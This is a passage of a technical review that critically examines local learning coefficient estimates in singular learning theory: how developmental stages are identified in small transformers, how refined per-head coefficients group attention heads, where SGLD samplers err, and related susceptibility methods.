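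The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the use of logarithmic time. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that, once these choices are fixed, the rule needs no further human judgment. That prevents anyone from adjusting individual boundaries to fit, but not from choosing the settings after seeing the curve. At least three of the eight boundaries depend directly on the tolerance: the one at 900 steps in the language model, and those at 1,000 and 126,000 steps in the regression transformer. In each case, the curve keeps moving in the same direction after the pause, so its slope need not cross zero. Publishing the boundaries for a range of smoothing levels and tolerances would show which ones are robust.

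The plateau at 900 steps may depend on how the text was divided into tokens. The researchers cut the standard vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens down to 5,000, which makes each common bigram much more frequent. They suggest this may have made the plateau more prominent. Repeating the runs with different random seeds can't test this possibility.

The shape of the LLC curve was reproducible across those runs. All five regression transformers went through LR1 to LR5, with little variation. But Hoogland and colleagues say their interpretations of the stages are specific to the main runs. Repeating the bigram and attention-head measurements on the other language models would be more informative, especially if the stages began at different times, because the measured changes should then move with the stage boundaries.

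A one-layer model could serve as a control. The induction circuit needs two layers, so if LM3 and LM4 reflect that circuit, a one-layer model should not have equivalent stages. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of a one-layer model with 3,091,336 parameters, but they used a tether three times as strong and steps three times as long as for the two-layer model. With these settings, a direction with low curvature contributes about a third as much to the estimate, so the sizes of the changes in the two models aren't comparable.

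Another objection is that the theory requires a negative log-likelihood for independent examples, but a transformer's training loss combines its errors at every position in a text, and these positions share most of their context. To address this, Hoogland and colleagues repeated some estimates on the regression transformer with a loss that meets the requirement because it uses contexts of random length. The eight checkpoints they compared stayed in the same order, and the estimates were almost identical except at the last checkpoint, where the usual loss gave a higher value. The agreement supports the main shape of the regression curve, but the difference at the last checkpoint casts further doubt on the small rise in LR5. Hoogland and colleagues expect the same to hold for language but did not test it.

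The errors at checkpoints that aren't minima, discussed in the previous section, can affect both networks as well.

Finally, the evidence is correlational. A network's weights determine both its behaviour and the geometry of its loss, so a large change in the weights could affect both without degeneracy causing anything. Hoogland and colleagues say future work should look for a causal connection. Researchers could prevent the two induction heads from forming and check whether the LLC changes of LM3 and LM4 disappear. This would test whether the circuit causes the changes in the estimate, but not whether degeneracy guides training.

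### Tests on other transformers

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Liam Carroll, Hoogland and two colleagues, is a better test in one respect, because the researchers could compare the networks with a known solution. It uses a similar regression task, but draws the rules from a fixed set instead of generating a new one each time. When the set is moderate in size, the networks at first behave like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any linear rule. Later they specialize in the rules in the set and lose this general ability.

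Carroll and colleagues attribute the switch to the changing tradeoff between loss and complexity in the free energy formula. The general solution corresponds to solution A in the earlier example, and the specialized one to solution B. The explanation holds only if the specialized solution has a higher LLC, and the researchers report that their LLC estimates support this prediction.

The sampler limits this support, since the short chains in this study mostly register directions with a curvature above about 0.17. A higher estimate could therefore mean only that the specialized solution has more steep directions. The result also shows that whether an LLC curve rises or falls doesn't identify the kind of change. Here the LLC should rise as the network specializes in certain rules, whereas in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer the estimate fell as the network specialized in inputs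 of typical size.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) provides a clear example of a missed stage. It follows transformers with two attention heads as they learn to sort lists of numbers. Many of them go through the same three stages:

- In initial learning, the loss falls rapidly and the LLC estimate rises.
- In head overlapping, both heads attend to and copy some of the same numbers.
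- In head specialization, the heads either divide the numbers between them or take on opposite roles, with one suppressing what the other copies. Some networks combine the two.

The researchers placed these boundaries by looking at the loss, the complexity measures and the heads' weights together. They accepted a change in a curve's steepness as a boundary, as well as a peak or a trough. They also considered a stricter rule that uses only peaks and troughs. Without inspecting the weights, they would have found head specialization under that rule but missed the head-overlapping stage. So a real change in how a network works can fail to show up in an LLC curve, even in a very simple task.

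No transformer in these studies is larger than the two-layer language model, which has 3.4 million parameters. LLC curves also exist for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but Urdshals and colleagues compared those curves with compressibility, not with the formation of particular structures. Research on the two-layer model has moved to smaller parts of the network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* uses the same five stages and adds a separate curve for each attention head.

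## Single attention heads and the refined coefficient

An LLC curve for a whole network can show that something changed during training, but not which part of the network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, George Wang, Hoogland and three colleagues adapt the estimate to single components and particular kinds of data. A weight-restricted LLC varies only the weights of a chosen component, such as one attention head, and holds the rest fixed. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code, instead of the loss on the training data.

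### Two changes to the estimator

Let v stand for the weights of one component, u for all the other weights, and L′ₙ for the average loss on the chosen data. The estimate becomes

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L′ₙ(u*, v)] − L′ₙ(u*, v*))

where the average is over sampled values of v near v*, and u stays fixed at u*. This requires two small changes to SGLD. The sampler drops the part of each update that would move u, and it takes both its gradients and its recorded losses from the chosen dataset. Researchers can use either refinement alone or both together.

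The coefficient being estimated is again a volume exponent, but the volume now contains only settings of v. This coefficient exists only if v* is a local minimum of the loss over v.

Weight restriction preserves this condition, because if no small change to the whole network lowers the training loss, no small change to one head can lower it either. But the coefficients of the parts don't add up to the coefficient of the network. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)², the network has λ = 1/2, and so does each weight when the other is frozen, because a frozen weight can't change to offset the other. For w₁²w₂² at the origin, the network also has λ = 1/2, but each weight alone has λ = 0, because freezing the other at zero keeps the loss at zero. A head can therefore have a low coefficient because of the values of weights outside it.

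Data refinement doesn't preserve the condition. Suppose 5% of the training data is code. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients on code and on everything else must cancel:

0.05·g_code + 0.95·g_rest = 0

The slope on code is then 19 times as steep as the slope on the rest, in the opposite direction. Unless both slopes are zero, some small change to the weights lowers the loss on code, so the data-refined LLC is undefined. The estimator still returns a number, but with Wang and colleagues' settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), a gradient of length g can lower that number by up to 4.5g².

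### Grouping heads by their curves

The experiment used the 16 attention heads of the two-layer language model from the previous section. Each estimate came from four chains of 200 steps of plain SGLD, with a step size of 0.001 and no burn-in. Skipping the burn-in lowers the average by only 2 to 3%, because the tether is so strong that even a flat direction reaches 63% of its eventual share within five steps. The strong tether causes a larger problem, though, because a direction needs a curvature of about 6.7 to contribute half its full share.

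The researchers determined what each head does without using the LLC. They replaced the head's output with its average over the data (mean ablation) and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose the most. They then checked automatically whether these tokens completed a repeated sequence, closed a bracket or finished a memorized phrase, and inspected the results by hand. This gave four types of head:

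| Type | Number of heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 in the first layer | Attends to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 1 in the first layer | Attends to the current token, for reasons not fully understood |
| Induction | 2 in the second layer | Continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 5 in the first layer, 6 in the second | Predicts common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, including matching brackets |

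Early in training, the heads' LLC curves looked alike, but they later diverged. Wang and colleagues ran four clustering algorithms on the curves for each layer, using two curves per head, one measured on the Pile and one on code from GitHub. One of the algorithms, K-means, divides curves into a chosen number of groups so that each curve lies close to its group's average.

In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. If the curves were unrelated to head type, a group of two heads would have a 1 in 28 chance of being the two induction heads. With more groups, two multigram heads that specialize in brackets and paired constructions such as "neither … nor" formed their own group. Another split among the multigram heads had no obvious explanation.

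The groups matched the head types less closely in the first layer. With two groups, one multigram head was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three groups, either that head or the current-token head split off, depending on the algorithm. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, because the standard measures of clustering quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer. This makes the agreement with the head types less impressive than if they had fixed the number beforehand.

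Three more training runs with different random seeds provide a better test. Two of the four networks, including the original, had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the others had one of each. Groups fitted to the original network's curves mostly matched the types of heads in the new networks, with exceptions such as a previous-token head that fell into the current-token group.

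Hoogland and colleagues found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five of their language-model runs, but Wang and colleagues report that some of their runs had no LM3, the stage in which the estimate for the whole network falls. In all of Wang and colleagues' runs, however, the estimates for multigram heads started to fall after LM2. Whether the whole-network estimate falls may depend on how changes in different heads balance out.

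### Shape and height

The grouping depends mostly on the shapes of the curves. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently using only the values at the end of training. Ordinary K-means also responds to height, because it treats parallel curves at different heights as far apart. But the groups hardly changed when the researchers removed differences in height and scale by subtracting each curve's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

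An error that multiplies all of a head's estimates by the same factor would therefore have little effect on the grouping. Errors that vary during training, such as those from the slope of the loss or the size of the weights, are more serious because they can change a curve's shape.

Wang and colleagues also measured whole-network curves on code, simple stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts and several human languages. Except on code, the curves looked like vertically shifted copies of the original. On some datasets, however, the fall in LM3 ran from about 5,500 to 8,000 steps instead of from 6,500 to 8,500. The researchers think a slight increase in nβ is a more likely cause than the data. If so, a minor change of settings can move a stage boundary by 1,000 steps.

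One finding does depend on how high the estimates are. Among the multigram heads, those with higher final estimates tended to have memorized more multigrams, while second-layer heads with lower estimates tended to follow simple rules such as induction or bracket matching. This fits the reading of the LLC as an amount of information, but the finding relies on the estimates ranking different heads correctly, which the tether makes doubtful. The product of a head's query and key weights determines where it attends, so doubling one set and halving the other (including any biases) changes neither the head's behaviour nor its true LLC. But it can change the estimate, as with the rescaled weights in ResNet-18. Nobody has shown that heads of different types have weights of comparable size.

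### Findings checked by ablation

The researchers also drew new hypotheses about the network from the refined estimates, then tested them with other methods. Head 1:6 means head 6 of layer 1, with both numbers counted from zero.

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost the same final estimate on the Pile, but the estimate for 1:6 was clearly higher on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialized in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this, because the predictions that worsened most without 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters.

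The code curves of these heads also peaked at different times, with 1:7 several thousand steps ahead of 1:6. To check whether the heads formed at different times, the researchers ablated each one separately and measured how much the network still benefited from earlier text. When they removed 1:7, the remaining benefit appeared around the time the curve for 1:6 peaked. When they removed 1:6, it appeared around the time the curve for 1:7 peaked. This is better evidence than the grouping, because the timing of both peaks agreed with a separate measurement.

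On code, the estimates rose for the induction heads and fell for the second-layer multigram heads, as Wang and colleagues had expected. The rise is more trustworthy than the fall, because a slope in the loss on code can only lower an estimate, so it could explain the fall but not the rise.

The main discovery was a circuit in which multigram heads in the two layers work together. To look for it, the researchers trained a one-layer network, which can learn only simple multigrams. They then used a new loss that measured how far the two-layer network's predictions were from those of the one-layer network. They intended the resulting estimate to measure how much information a head holds about simple multigrams.

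The new estimates began to fall relative to the ordinary ones around LM3. Unexpectedly, the multigram heads in the first layer had some of the largest relative falls. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads were forgetting simple multigrams and beginning to pass information to the second layer.

The estimates alone are weak evidence for this idea. The two-layer network starts to behave differently from the one-layer network at about the same time, so its weights move away from any minimum of the new loss. The slope of that loss at the weights grows, which would lower the estimates even if no head lost anything it had learned.

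The other evidence is stronger:

- At 8,500 steps, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, these words were no longer among the predictions it affected most, and it mainly helped with brackets and similar patterns.
- Another first-layer head, 0:0, at first predicted the last word of phrases such as "years ago". Head 1:0 later took over this task.
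- Head 1:5 closes brackets. The researchers ablated the first-layer multigram heads but let the effect reach only head 1:5, a method known as path patching. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones.
- A measure of how strongly second-layer heads read from first-layer heads rose for the multigram heads during LM4.

The LLC estimates helped the researchers decide where to look, but most of the evidence confirming the circuit came from the ablations. The paper doesn't report how many features of the curves turned out to be false leads, so we can't tell from its successes how often such a lead is right.

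### Curvature and ablation as alternatives

Simpler measures show some of the same structure. Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace for the same language model, which fills a gap in the earlier comparison on the regression transformer. The trace for the whole network showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. It kept rising after LM4, when the LLC estimate had nearly levelled off.

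The trace partly separated the types of single head in the first layer. In the second layer, one induction head looked much like the multigram heads by this measure. The trace curves were also noisier, so their peaks were hard to locate. The authors therefore consider the LLC the clearer measure, although they note that the trace's settings are easier to choose.

Curvature alone, without any other degeneracy, could explain the difference between the two measures. Each direction can add at most ½ to the LLC estimate, so if the loss became steeper after LM4 mainly in directions that were already steep, the trace would rise while the LLC estimate barely changed.

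Ablation scores, which measure how much the loss rises when a head's output is replaced, also separated most of the types and generally took less computation. The LLC estimate, the Hessian trace and one kind of ablation score gave very similar final rankings of the heads, so the final LLC estimate adds little to the simpler measures. The LLC curves were more useful for following the heads through training.

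In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) directly separated curvature from higher-order effects. They studied Pythia-1B at all 154 public checkpoints. The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers. As a reference, they identified a bracket-matching circuit using only interventions.

They measured loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. They also kept the sampled weights inside a region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. For each set of samples, they compared the estimate with the value that curvature alone would give.

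Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its effect on bracket matching (median partial rank correlation 0.51), but much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the directions that the data constrain, which is closer to the true LLC, was more specific to each component. It also correlated with changes in causal effect across all components, but it did not track the growth of circuit components that had already formed. A head's geometry is therefore related to its function, but a rising curve does not reliably show that the head is becoming more important to a particular task.

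### The sampler check on an attention head

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether their results on deep linear networks hold for attention heads. They trained an attention-only transformer with four layers, eight heads per layer and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They used plain SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD, the adaptive sampler that had performed well on large linear networks, to estimate weight-restricted LLCs during training. They ran each sampler at four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003.

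The published comparison shows one head, the second in the third layer. RMSProp-SGLD gave similar curves across a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. It returned NaN when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves and could return plausible but wrong values without an obvious warning.

The test shows that some of the SGLD curves are wrong, because they differ for the same head. The RMSProp curves are consistent, but the test can't show that they are correct because no exact LLC is available for this head. Estimates can be consistent and still wrong, as when RMSProp-SGLD consistently overestimated the LLC at generic minima of small linear networks.

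The samplers also take different actual step sizes in this comparison, because RMSProp-SGLD rescales the chosen step size for each weight. For a weight with a typical gradient of 0.01, RMSProp-SGLD set to 0.0001 takes steps like those of plain SGLD at 0.01. Part of the advantage could therefore come from a better range of steps, and comparing the samplers at matched distances would help show how much.

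The result matters for the 16 head curves because Wang and colleagues made them with plain SGLD at a step size of 0.001, one of the four values in the later test. The quadratic example shows how this step size could distort comparisons between heads. With their settings, a direction of curvature 100 should contribute 0.47 to the estimate, but the finite steps would inflate this to about 2.3. Above a curvature of about 127, the sampler would become unstable. The researchers estimated that the largest curvature of the whole network during training was about 5,000, but we can't tell from this whether any single head had directions that steep.

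An error of this kind could help separate the heads if heads of one type had steeper directions than the others. The groups would then be real, but the curves would not be measuring only the LLC. The agreement with ablation and the results from other seeds make it unlikely that the groups are just sampling noise, but they don't rule out a sampling error that depends on the type of head.

Each curve in Hitchcock and Hoogland's test took about 15 minutes on one Google TPU chip. At that speed, repeating the estimates for all 16 heads at two step sizes would take about eight hours. If the groups and the timing of the peaks stayed the same with RMSProp-SGLD, the main findings would no longer depend on the weaker sampler. Until then, there is more reason to trust the shapes of the original curves than their heights, and very little reason to trust small differences in height.

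### Other measures from the same samples

Researchers have since used local samples to measure more than the average loss. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small change in the data. The susceptibility of component C to a token y in context x is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of C change, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and the covariance is over the local posterior. The researchers subtract each head's average. A negative value then means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely, which they interpret as a sign that the head helps predict y. A positive value suggests that the head works against predicting y.

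The average of φ_C is closely related to the weight-restricted LLC, so Baker and colleagues describe a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC as the data changes. They applied the method to the same type of two-layer model, with 3 million parameters, and found patterns that separated induction heads from multigram heads. Susceptibilities correlated little with the loss on each token or with the effect of ablation, so they did not simply duplicate those simpler measures.

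*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also studies a model with 3 million parameters. It describes each token by 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, and projects the results onto a map. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the analysis to 780,000 tokens in context from 13 parts of the Pile, and uses preconditioned rather than plain SGLD.

Two related methods appeared in 2025. The loss kernel, from Maxwell Adam, Zach Furman and Hoogland, compares examples by how their losses vary together when the weights change. Bayesian influence functions, from Philipp Kreer and colleagues, use local sampling to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

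The success of these methods is some evidence that local samples contain useful information about a network. It is weak evidence that the sampler reproduces the intended distribution, and almost no evidence about the accuracy of LLC estimates. Suppose a sampler added Gaussian noise of variance s² to every weight, regardless of the loss. For small s, the covariance between the losses on two examples would be about s² times the dot product of their gradients. Examples that depend on the weights in similar ways would still have a high covariance, even though the sampling distribution would not depend on the volume of the low-loss region.

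Susceptibilities are similarly insensitive to some errors. Near a minimum, small Gaussian noise in one head's weights would give a covariance that depends on how much the steep directions of the overall loss overlap with those of a particular token's loss. Baker and colleagues standardize each head's values before looking for patterns, which would remove an error that multiplied all of those values by the same factor. That error would make an LLC estimate wrong by the same factor.

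How far the weights move is a more serious concern in large models. Ji and colleagues report that researchers have applied LLC estimates and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. But when Ji and colleagues tested Pythia-1B, the usual tether let SGLD move each weight by several times its original size, which changed the model's predictions. A tether strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. Comparing SGLD with plain Gaussian noise of the same size would show how much the loss contributes to the results of any of these methods.
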